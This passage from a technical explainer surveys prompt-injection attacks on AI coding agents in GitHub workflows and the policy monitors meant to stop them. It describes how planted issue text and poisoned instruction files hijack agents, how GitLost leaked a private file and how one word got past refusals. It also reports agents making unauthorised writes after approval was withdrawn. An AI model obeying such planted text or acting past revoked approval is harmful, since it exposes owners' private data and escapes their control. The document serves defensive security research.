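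Even if every confirmed case were in a different workflow, fewer than 4% of the workflows would be affected. That may be an underestimate, because the tool may have missed vulnerable workflows. Its 95.6% precision means only that it raised few false alarms. The 496 cases differ in how much an attacker could gain. Most maintainers hadn't answered the reports, but those who had rarely disputed them.

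### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

Analysing files can't show whether a model would follow a stranger's text, or whether something on the runner would block the resulting action. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests both by running real workflows. Its software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, adds the hostile text and lets GitHub start the run. It then checks the repository for changes and deletes it.

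Researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, using four agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline. The attacks aimed to steal credentials, distort code reviews or disrupt the service, and some used configuration files. No maintainer approved the runs before they started. Each agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack.

Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs of each scenario had the same outcome. The outcomes would probably vary more if they depended mainly on whether a model happened to resist. The researchers attribute the most serious failures to how workflows handle files and credentials.

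One cause was the instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, in which maintainers tell coding agents how to work. When an agent reviews a pull request, the runner may load the pull request's version of that file. An outsider's unapproved text then reaches the agent as guidance from the maintainers. Newer models increasingly resist instructions in the body of a pull request, but they have much less reason to resist what appears to be guidance from their operator. Two of these attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

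For a success rate, the nearest thing in the study is a set of 69 attack channels, of which 14 worked in live runs (20%). The researchers had deliberately included channels that the infrastructure blocks, so this isn't the chance that an attack on some real project would succeed. Its purpose was to test three existing simulators, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them:

| Simulator | Working attacks it detected, of 14 | Blocked attacks it predicted would work, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
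|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the better agreement scores got them by predicting that every attack would fail. The simulators lacked details of a real runner, such as credentials left in its files or blocks on its network access. Isbarov and colleagues point out that these simulators were not designed for workflows. Still, a company that relied on them to approve an agent could wrongly believe the agent was safe.

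The Gemini result needs a qualification because the researchers switched that workflow's trigger to `pull_request_target` so that runs for forks could use secrets. The other workflows used the providers' published configurations. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether a review had missed a malicious change, but they checked each reported verdict themselves.

Their search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Some of these workflows will require a maintainer's approval before the agent starts. Withholding approval stops all the attacks in the study, but then the contribution gets no automatic review.

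### GitHub Agentic Workflows, stage by stage

GitHub designed its own system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. GitHub Agentic Workflows went into preview in February 2026. If Acme used it to sort issues, a run would go through these stages, which come mainly from GitHub's *Security Architecture*:

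1. Ana writes the task in English in a Markdown file, with settings at the top. A compiler checks the settings and produces an ordinary workflow. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects write permissions for the agent.
2. Someone opens an issue. A first job checks whether that person may trigger the workflow. Another step cleans the issue's text by disabling mentions of users, removing links to untrusted sites and shortening very long texts.
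3. The agent starts in its own container on the runner, with read-only access to GitHub.
4. The agent reads through GitHub's MCP server, which runs in a different container. When it wants to change something, it can only submit a proposal to a second MCP server, for safe outputs, which saves the proposal in a file.
5. After the agent has finished, a detection job examines the file.
6. If the detection job finds no threat, separate jobs with the necessary write permissions carry out the proposals.

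The cleaning in step 2 removes some technical tricks, but a polite request in plain English passes through unchanged.

#### Credentials and the network

By default, everything in a GitHub Actions run shares one trust domain, so an agent could find other programs' credentials in files or environment variables. Agentic Workflows keeps these credentials in containers separate from the agent. A gateway holds the token for GitHub's MCP server, and a proxy holds the key for the model. The agent sends its requests to the gateway and the proxy, and never receives the token or the key.

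This stops the agent from giving the token to anyone else. The agent can still use the gateway to read anything the token covers, just as an agent on Ana's laptop could use a login helper without having her password. GitHub warns against relying on the model proxy to authenticate callers, because any code in the agent's container can use it.

A firewall limits the agent's internet traffic to a list of permitted domains. A hijacked agent therefore can't send what it has read to an attacker's website unless the attacker controls something on a permitted domain.

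#### Safe outputs and the detection job

Safe outputs limit what the agent can write in three ways. Ana chooses the kinds of change the agent may propose, such as labels but not comments. She can also set a maximum number of changes, and fixed rules then check their content, for instance to remove secrets or unwanted links. For Acme's task she could allow only labels, which would leave a hijacked agent with very limited means of publishing anything.

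The detection job also uses a language model, by default the same one the agent uses, with instructions to look for threats. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists three: prompt injection, leaked secrets such as passwords, and malicious code changes. If the model reports any of them, or if the job fails to run properly, GitHub applies none of the proposals. The model receives the proposals, any code changes and the workflow's original instructions, but has no access to the live repositories.

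None of the three categories covers private text that contains no secret. If an agent put a description of Acme's pricing rules into a public comment, the model could flag the comment only if it detected an injection, or if Ana had added her own instructions about such material.

#### The list of repositories

With the default token, the agent can read anything public and the repository that contains the workflow. To read any other private repository, it needs an extra credential, such as a fine-grained personal token or a GitHub App. Workflow authors can also limit the agent's GitHub tools to certain repositories with the `allowed-repos` setting. Its value can be `current` (the workflow's own repository), `public`, a list of names or patterns, or `all` (everything the token covers). The default is `all`.

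GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* notes that the setting can only remove access. Listing `acme/billing` therefore has no effect if the token doesn't cover that repository.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on this system. Levi (2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the owner's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers used their own account, with a public repository named `poc` and a private one named `testlocal`.

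They opened an issue in `poc` that looked like a follow-up from a sales manager after a customer meeting. It contained routine questions and a request for the contents of a file in the private repository. Once the issue was assigned, the workflow started, and the agent read the README file in both repositories. It then posted a public comment that answered the questions and included the private file's contents.

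The private README contained only a title and a short description, so the demonstration exposed nothing valuable. The same method would have worked for any text the agent could read.

Accounts of the attack differ on some details. Noma says an automation assigned the issue, but MCP Directory's *GitLost: GitHub Agent Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) names Copilot as the agent, but the published configuration names Claude Opus 4.6.

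#### What the safeguards did

Most of GitHub's safeguards did what GitHub had designed them to do:

| Safeguard | Effect in GitLost |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent could not change either repository |
| Credentials in separate containers | The attacker never needed to steal the token, because the gateway used it on the agent's behalf |
| Firewall | The text left in a proposed comment, not over the agent's own connection |
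| Safe outputs | The workflow allowed a comment, and the agent proposed one |
| Removal of secrets | The file contained no password or key to remove |
| Threat detection | The comment appeared, so the job either passed it or was off |

Noma reports that GitHub's guardrails at first prevented the leak. The researchers then tried variations and found that adding one connecting word before the request made the model answer instead of refusing. The earlier refusals seem more likely to have come from the agent's own model than from the detection job, because Noma describes a model that stopped refusing, and Expert Insights likewise writes that built-in guardrails refused the request when it stood alone. MCP Directory instead takes the result to mean that the word got past the detection job. If the refusals did come from the agent's model, the detection job must have failed separately, unless it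 was off.

A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) suggests that the word made the request look like part of the existing task, which is plausible. The detection model may have made the same mistake, and since it had no access to the repositories, it may not have known that `testlocal` was private.

It is less clear why the agent received the issue at all. GitHub filters what an agent reads from public repositories by the author's standing in the repository, and by default it should block an outsider's issue. The researchers may have opened the issue from the owner's account, or the workflow may have put the issue's text directly into the prompt, bypassing the filter, which works on the results of the agent's tool calls.

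### How a read-only agent leaks

Read-only access protects a repository from changes but not from disclosure. In GitLost, the agent's job could read private files but could not publish anything. A separate job, which had no need to read private files, posted the comment. GitHub kept these permissions apart as intended, but the private text still reached the second job through the proposal file, which exists to carry text between the two.

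Suppose A is the set of repositories the agent can read, and B is the set of places where the later job can publish. The possible flows of data are:

`A × B`

Data can flow from any source the agent can read to any destination its output can reach. In GitLost, the sources were `poc` and `testlocal`, and the only destination was the comments on an issue in `poc`. The leak was the flow from `testlocal` to the public comment. Making the agent read-only removes its direct route to the destination but leaves the same flows possible. Acme can remove flows only by reducing the sources or destinations, or by adding a check on the source and destination together.

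GitLost is thus a case of the prompt-to-script pattern, in which ordinary software acts on a model's output. The safe-outputs setting allowed one comment, and nothing in the published configuration restricted which private material that comment could contain. This is because, according to GitHub's documentation, the gateway accepts every write to the safe-outputs server if the repository setting is `all` or `public`.

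### Vulnerability or misconfiguration?

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows. Several developers who commented on the researchers' test issue disagreed, and MCP Directory quotes some of them. One pointed out that the researchers had chosen to create a token, give it access to private repositories and hand it to an agent. Another noted that GitHub's documentation already advised authors to grant access to as few repositories as possible. On Hacker News, a user compared the set-up to running outsiders' code in a job that has access to secrets.

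The critics are right that the agent couldn't have read `testlocal` with the default `GITHUB_TOKEN`, whatever the issue contained. Noma stated that an attacker only had to open an issue "and wait", but the attack also required an organisation that had given the agent a broader credential and ran the workflow on issues from outside.

MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it depends on, and that what matters is how many organisations have set them up for their own reasons. It guesses that quite a few have, but gives no count. Noma sells products for controlling agents' access, so it isn't neutral about how much this matters either.

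GitHub's design makes the mistake easier to make than the critics suggest. An administrator can store the broader token as a secret named `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, and the system then uses it even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. Acme might do this so that one workflow can compile release notes from several private repositories. Another workflow in the same repository, which answers strangers' issues, would apparently get the same token. Someone reviewing that workflow's file would see only the modest read permissions at the top, as in the published GitLost configuration. Because the repository setting defaults to `all`, nothing else would limit the token's access.

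One Hacker News user proposed giving an agent no permissions that its user lacks. That would have stopped GitLost only if "user" meant the person who wrote the issue. The person who assigned it could presumably read `testlocal`, so limiting the agent to that person's permissions would not have prevented the leak. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi also stresses the gap between the attacker's access and that of the agent, which he calls "a credentialed actor".

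#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it and, according to TNW, proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when TNW reported on the attack, and it did not answer questions from the news site The Register. MCP Directory found no code fix or public statement.

GitHub generally treats authors as responsible for the configuration. Its *gh aw* software page tells them to review permissions, tools and network access before they use a workflow, and warns that "even then things can still go wrong".

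Agentic workflows have also been able to run with the built-in token since June 2026 (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). But they still need an extra credential to read another private repository, so the condition that made GitLost possible can still occur.

### Would a repository list have stopped the leak?

A suitable list would have stopped GitLost at the point where the agent tried to read `testlocal`, even with the broad token. For `poc`, the setting could have looked like this:

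```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
```

GitHub requires the last line whenever the list is present. The value `none` lets the agent read issues from anyone, which a workflow for sorting strangers' issues needs. The result depends on what the author puts in the list:

| Value of `allowed-repos` | Can the agent read `testlocal`? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, or `all` | Yes | The leak succeeds |
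| Everything under the same owner | Yes | The leak succeeds |
| `public` | No | The gateway blocks the read |
| `current` | No | The gateway blocks the read |

GitHub's own maintenance example uses the kind of pattern shown in the second row, `myorg/*`, to prevent unnecessary reading across repositories. The pattern keeps the agent out of other organisations' repositories, but it would not have separated the public and private repositories in GitLost, because they had the same owner. An administrator who copied the example could reasonably think the problem was solved.

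The gateway applies the list outside the model, so the issue's text cannot extend it. However, the gateway covers only the agent's GitHub tools, not private files that reach the runner some other way, such as files downloaded by an earlier step.

`current` does not hinder Acme's issue sorting, because the agent needs only `acme/site`. For the agent to investigate the customer's double charge, Acme would have to add `acme/billing` to the list, so the list would not protect the billing code during that task.

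## Checking each tool call against a policy

GitHub's `allowed-repos` setting compares each of the agent's reads with a fixed list, so it can't allow `acme/billing` for one task and refuse it for the next. A check can be more selective if it also uses the current task and the agent's earlier calls.

A reference monitor can check each tool call against a policy. It is a component outside the model that every access must pass through, and it allows or denies each access by fixed rules. The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and receives the tool's name, the arguments, the task and the session history. It then returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".

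```
for each call (tool, args) that the agent proposes:
    decision = deny
    for rule in policy[task], strictest rules first:
        if rule matches (tool, args, history):
            decision = rule.decision      # allow, deny or ask
            break
    if decision == ask:
        decision = a person's answer
    if decision == allow:
        result = run(tool, args)
        add (tool, args) to history
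    else:
        result = "not allowed"
    return result to the agent
```

A call that matches no rule fails by default. The text of issue 14 can still influence which calls the agent proposes, but it can't change the rules the monitor applies to them. The monitor has to keep the history itself, because the Model Context Protocol no longer groups messages into sessions.

### One repository per session

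The simplest useful policy comes from Invariant Labs, which published it with the GitHub demonstration. Its rule compares the `owner` and `repo` arguments of each pair of calls in a session:

```
deny if an earlier call used (owner1, repo1)
    and this call uses (owner2, repo2)
    and (owner1 ≠ owner2 or repo1 ≠ repo2)
```

On Tuesday, when Ana's agent sorts the issues in `acme/site` and reads the stranger's instructions, the rule works like this:

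| Call | Repository | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | `acme/site` | Allow |
| `issue_read`, issue 14 | `acme/site` | Allow |
| `get_file_contents` | `acme/billing` | Deny |
| `issue_write`, add a label | `acme/site` | Allow |

On Monday, when Ana asked for a fix in `acme/billing`, the same rule would have allowed the agent to read the billing file. GitHub's own check treats both days the same, but the rule distinguishes between them without anyone having to name a repository in advance. Invariant Labs prefers the rule to narrow tokens for this reason, arguing that token permissions are often too rigid for agents.

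The rule is hard to apply to calls that don't name a single repository, such as `search_code`. If the administrator exempts this tool from the rule, the agent can find passages of billing code through a search and post them in `acme/site` without naming a second repository. If the rule covers the tool, the monitor has no `repo` argument to compare, so it has to parse the query and refuse any search that could return results from outside the session's repository.

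Listing repositories causes a similar problem, since the names of private repositories can be sensitive. Here the monitor could allow the call and remove everything except `acme/site` from the result. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a monitor that filters records and fields in this way before the response reaches the model. In one of their trials, however, an agent used the number of filtered rows to work out something about the hidden data.

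The rule blocks a lot of legitimate work besides investigating the customer's double charge. Ana's agent can't compile release notes from several repositories. It also can't contribute to an open-source project by changing Ana's fork and then opening a pull request in the original repository, because the two have different owners. A developer who runs into these refusals every day will probably switch the rule off.

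### Progent: rules over tools and arguments

A more flexible policy lists the calls that a particular task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system in which each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. The monitor applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, when a call is blocked, the agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

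Ana's policy for sorting issues could look like this in a simplified version of Progent's notation:

```
allow list_issues  when { owner == "acme" and repo == "site" }
allow issue_read   when { owner == "acme" and repo == "site" }
allow issue_write  when { owner == "acme" and repo == "site"
                          and method == "update"
                          and labels in permitted_labels }
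```

Here `permitted_labels` stands for the combinations of labels that Ana accepts. No rule covers `get_file_contents` or `search_code`, so the agent can't read the billing code with either tool.

However, this three-line policy has a hole that is easy to miss. `issue_write` can also change the title and text of an issue, and the last rule doesn't restrict those arguments. An agent could set a permitted label and, in the same call, replace the issue's public text with something it had read. To close the hole, Ana has to reject every argument that the rule doesn't mention.

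#### Changing the policy during the task

Ana doesn't have to write these rules herself, because Progent uses a language model to write the first policy from her request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. Its input leaves out the call's result, which may contain hostile text. If it decides on a change, a model then drafts a new policy, this time with the result in its input.

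An attacker can influence that draft, so Progent checks it with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold together. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed policy. The solver tests whether:

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Limiting `issue_write` to the issues that `list_issues` returned would pass this test. Adding `get_file_contents` for `acme/billing` would fail it, so the change would need approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, whatever the model proposes.

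In tests on AgentDojo, which places hostile instructions in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as the agent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

These results provide little information about the solver, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. Nearly all the protection must have come from the model writing sensible policies, and the first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

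One part of the set-up would be unsafe for Ana. In every AgentDojo task, the researchers allowed "non-sensitive, read-only tools" so that the agent could gather information. On a code hosting platform, the same tool reads both public documentation and private billing code, so whether a call is sensitive depends on its arguments. A standing permission for `get_file_contents` would again give the agent access to `acme/billing`.

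### AC4A: permissions over resources

Progent attaches rules to tools, so an administrator who wants to protect `acme/billing` has to consider every tool that can reach it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. The application's developers arrange its resources in a hierarchy. For GitHub, the levels could be owner, then repository, then issues and files. Each permission combines an action with a place in the hierarchy and covers everything below that place.

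The developers also write a function that translates each call into the permissions it needs. A question mark stands for every possible value:

| Call | Permission it needs |
|---|---|
| `issue_read`, `acme/site`, issue 14 | Read `Owner(acme)::Repo(site)::Issue(14)` |
| `get_file_contents`, `acme/billing`, `charge.py` | Read `Owner(acme)::Repo(billing)::File(charge.py)` |
| `search_code` with `repo:acme/site` | Read `Owner(acme)::Repo(site)::File(?)` |
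| `search_code` with no repository | Read `Owner(?)::Repo(?)::File(?)` |

AC4A takes the access a call needs, subtracts what the agent's permissions cover, and allows the call only if nothing is left. Suppose Ana has granted the agent read access to `Owner(acme)::Repo(site)`. A search within that repository passes, but a search across all repositories fails because her grant covers only part of the access it needs. AC4A handles search and listing better than Invariant's rule because a call that names no repository needs permission for all of them.

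The check is reliable only if the translation is correct. If the function returns that a search needs only `acme/site` when it actually covers the whole company, AC4A will allow it. Sharma and Grossman advise requiring broad permissions for any call the function doesn't recognise, so that new tools fail until someone has described them. They consider writing and maintaining these translations their system's biggest practical limitation.

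AC4A also works for agents that use a web browser, by covering parts of the page that the agent has no permission to see. The default is riskier in the browser because anything the configuration doesn't mention stays visible, so a redesign of GitHub's website could expose private text until someone updated the configuration.

Sharma and Grossman tested the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on booking a flight with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. In the flight test, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event. These demonstrations show that the checks work as described, but they don't measure attack success, task completion or delay.

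Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them, so they can carry over from one task to the next, much like the scopes that accumulate in a token through step-up authorisation.

### ToolFence: a plan made before reading

A monitor that checks only tool names misses attacks in which the agent uses the expected tool with the wrong argument. For example, an agent allowed to read files in `acme/site` can use the same tool to read `acme/billing`. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on where each argument comes from.

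Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities. It sees only the request and a trusted description of the tools, so neither a hostile issue nor a hostile tool description can influence the list. Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect it has, how often the agent may use it and a source for every argument. There are three possible sources:

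- The value must appear in the user's request or in a trusted record. In Ana's case, this applies to `acme` and `site`.
- The value must come from the result of a particular earlier call. An issue number, for example, has to appear in the output of `list_issues`.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because it gives no access to anything.

An ordinary program then checks each call against the list. It also rejects any call with an argument that the capability doesn't declare, which would have fixed the gap in Ana's three-line policy. The program tracks how far the task has progressed so that it can refuse a step that comes too early. Before running a call, it reserves one use of the capability. It treats results from tools as data, which can supply an issue number but can't create a capability.

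If the agent needs something the plan left out, a second model reviews the request and may grant a new capability. In an ablation (a test that removes one part of a system at a time), both the source checks and these later grants proved important. Li and colleagues ran it on ASB with the model Llama 3.3 70B:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
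| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without later grants | 4.8% | 35.8% |

Without the permissions granted later, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence. A plan made before the agent reads anything is safe from text written by strangers, but it may leave out steps that the agent can discover only by reading.

### What the measurements show

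The table shows what each design's developers report. Task completion figures are for tasks without an attack, and the ToolFence rows are for the model Qwen3-max.

| Design | Test | Attack success, before and after | Task completion, before and after | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | No delay reported |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same | No delay reported |
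| AC4A | Two case studies | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2% to 0% | 66.3% to 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
| ToolFence | ASB | 40.2% to 4.2% | 71.5% to 67.2% | Not reported for this model |
| ToolFence | MCPTox (hostile tool descriptions) | 38.1% to 6.1% | 67.2% to 65.4% | Not reported |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% to 29.4% | 62.4% to 61.1% | Not reported |

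The Progent and ToolFence results aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different models and attacks. The average running time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds across 200 AgentDojo cases. Li and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown, almost thirteenfold, for CaMeL, which tracks data through a special interpreter.

The AgentLAB figure is the most worrying for Ana. AgentLAB's attacks spread their instructions over several records, so that each step seems to follow naturally from the one before. An attacker could do the same on GitHub with a few linked issues. According to Li and colleagues, the model that reviews new requests may then grant overly broad permissions.

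None of these tests used a code hosting platform. The GitInject study found that AgentDojo results were a poor predictor of results in live GitHub workflows, although it evaluated AgentDojo as an attack simulator, not as a test of defences. The figures are decent evidence that policy checks stop many simple injections, but Acme can't use them to estimate its own risk.

In the double-charge example, all three designs leave the same gap as a narrow token. A rule can limit the agent to one repository and issue number, but it has to leave the text of the public comment unrestricted, so the agent could still copy data from the file into it. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires. To catch this leak, the monitor would need labels that follow the data from the file to the comment.

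### Who writes the policy

A monitor enforces its policy even if the policy is bad. An administrator, the user or a model can write the policy, and each tends to make different mistakes.

#### The administrator

An administrator knows which repositories are sensitive but not what each user will ask an agent to do. A policy broad enough for everyone's tasks will allow more than most of them need, and a stricter one will block some people's work. Many projects have no policy. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined agent configuration files from 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflow files. The exact share is uncertain because the program used to detect these declarations found only 31 genuine cases, and Madatha calls it fragile.

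Declared permissions can still be too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

A carefully written policy can work well. Millstone and colleagues tested agents on imitations of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for managing office requests. A run failed if protected data entered the agent's context or appeared in its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden action. With instructions alone, 57.6% of the main runs failed, compared with 0.2% when a monitor also enforced the owner's policy.

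The share of requests that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the higher figure includes work that exposed protected data. The share of runs that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. The researchers controlled the tasks and the policies, so the results show what a monitor can do with a suitable policy but don't measure how often a busy administrator would write one.

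#### The user

Ana knows what she wants, but her requests may be vague. "Deal with issue 14" could mean adding a label or changing the billing code. She may also bring hostile text into the request herself. In one ToolFence test, the user's request described the attacker's bank account as belonging to a new landlord. The monitor allowed the payment because the account number came from the user, a trusted source. Ana would make the same mistake if she copied into her request a stranger's instructions from an issue that looked like steps for reproducing a bug.

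In some designs, users also have to approve changes to the policy. Progent's guarantee no longer holds if a user approves a change by mistake, because the solver checks only whether the change expands what the policy allows, not whether the expansion is appropriate.

#### A model

A model can write a policy for every request in seconds. If it writes the policy before the agent has read anything, it has to predict which steps the task will need. If it writes or changes the policy later, it can use more information, but a stranger may have written some of it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the updates to loosen the policy. Progent's solver and approval step address this danger only if the approver sometimes rejects updates.

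#### Combining them

It is probably most sensible for the administrator to set an upper limit on permissions and for a model to write a narrower policy for each task within that limit. Millstone and colleagues use two layers of this kind. Only the data's owner can permit a call, and an agent's policy can only restrict it further.

Progent instead applies the administrator's general policy first, and consults the task's policy only if the general one neither allows nor forbids the call. This means the task's policy can allow calls that the general policy doesn't cover, although Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the general policy alone. If Acme's administrator leaves `acme/billing` out of the general policy, the model can write a rule that allows it. And if the administrator allows all reading, the model can't restrict a task that needs only issues to reading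 issues. An administrator who wants a firm limit therefore has to write rules that explicitly forbid calls, and keep general permissions to a minimum.

### When the agent finds out what it needs

Even a good policy written at the start may be too narrow. When Ana asks the agent to fix a failing build, it has to read the error to identify which files to change. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege for such cases. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily obtain more, up to a limit its owner has set.

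Every extra permission has a time limit and draws on a slowly refilling budget for as long as the agent holds it. When the time or the budget runs out, the agent goes back to the baseline. The agent sees in advance how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or give up a permission it no longer needs.

A fixed limit also applies regardless of budget. In the paper's example, a session may not combine untrusted text, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The session still counts as having accessed private data after the permission expires, because the data remains in the model's context.

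The cost rises as the session approaches this ceiling. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

`(total power of the extra permissions) / (1 − φ)`

Reading has a power of 1 and writing a power of 3. φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination's three elements that the session already contains. If an agent has read public issues, one element is present and φ is 1/3. Permission to read a public repository's code then uses 1 / (2/3), or 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write there introduces a second element and raises φ to 2/3, so the two permissions together use 4 / (1/3), or 12 units a minute.

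In the worked example, an agent fixing a build reads the code first, requests write access only once it knows the fix, and gives up both permissions afterwards. This uses 93 units and six minutes of write access. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units.

In the example, an agent then reads an issue containing instructions to collect and publish private code. The agent gains access to eight private repositories, one after another, until the next would exceed its budget. The ceiling blocks its attempt to open a public pull request. As Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, the ceiling prevented the leak, and the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read. A budget can't do much more than that, since a disclosure takes only seconds.

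These numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the costs, and there is some reason to doubt it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which six of eleven agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time, although a weaker tool would have been enough. They suggest comparing agents that only see the costs with agents that also face an enforced budget.

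In Ana's double-charge case, the proposal would let the agent obtain temporary access to `acme/billing` after reading the customer's report, but the ceiling would then block the agent's public reply. Ana would have to approve an exception or pass a cleaned-up answer to a separate session.

### Checking again at the moment of writing

A correct decision can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose the monitor allows Ana's agent to write a summary of the billing fault to another Acme repository, `acme/docs`, because it is private. While the agent drafts the summary, a colleague makes `acme/docs` public. The agent sends the text, GitHub confirms that Ana's token may write there, and the summary appears on a public page.

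Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about reusing the results of earlier checks, and the risk is greater with agents because they may work for a long time between approval and action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published and repaired vulnerabilities of this general kind from three agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did.

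Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which means checking at the moment when a change becomes permanent. For the summary in `acme/docs`, the check would require that:

- Ana's approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it still hold, so the repository is still private.
- Any earlier steps it depends on have finished.
- The repository and the text are exactly the ones she approved.
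- Nobody has cancelled this branch of the agent's work.

A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose Ana approves a change to version 7 of a document. A colleague then produces version 8, and Ana approves a change to that version but later withdraws her approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find one approval that is still in force (the one for version 7) and another that names the current version (the withdrawn one), and allow a change to version 8 even though no valid approval covers it.

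In one set of tests, agents fixed bugs using OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, and then published the result. The researcher withdrew permission to publish to the production system before the agents had finished. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all twelve unauthorised writes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, while a service with the full check accepted none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents instead published to a test system that their instructions named as an authorised fallback. The extra checking added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

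Telling the agent that an approval has changed helps, but it doesn't replace checking each tool call. In a separate test with five models, timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that could have shown them the approval had changed.

The check and the write have to happen as one indivisible operation, or the facts the check relied on could change in between. For cases where Acme keeps the approvals and another service stores the data, Santos-Grueiro suggests that the approval system issue a short-lived reservation for one exact change. The storage service then uses up the reservation as part of the write.

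GitHub would have to support such reservations for Ana's agent to get the full protection. Without them, Acme can still have the program that holds the token repeat the check just before sending the request. That would reduce the time between the check and the request's arrival at GitHub from the time the agent spends drafting to a fraction of a second.

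## Tracking data from what is read to what is published

In the double-charge example, every check described so far would let the agent copy billing code into its public reply, because nothing connects the text of the reply with the file the agent read earlier. A simple remedy is to handle the private file and the public reply in separate sessions. A more precise one is to label data when the agent reads it and check the labels when the agent writes.

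### Three abilities in one session

A simple way to prevent leaks is to avoid giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts any tool that can load an image or show the user a link to click as a way to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since 2023, and writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them by blocking the route the data took out. People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid combining all three.

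Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't be restarted with an empty context, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

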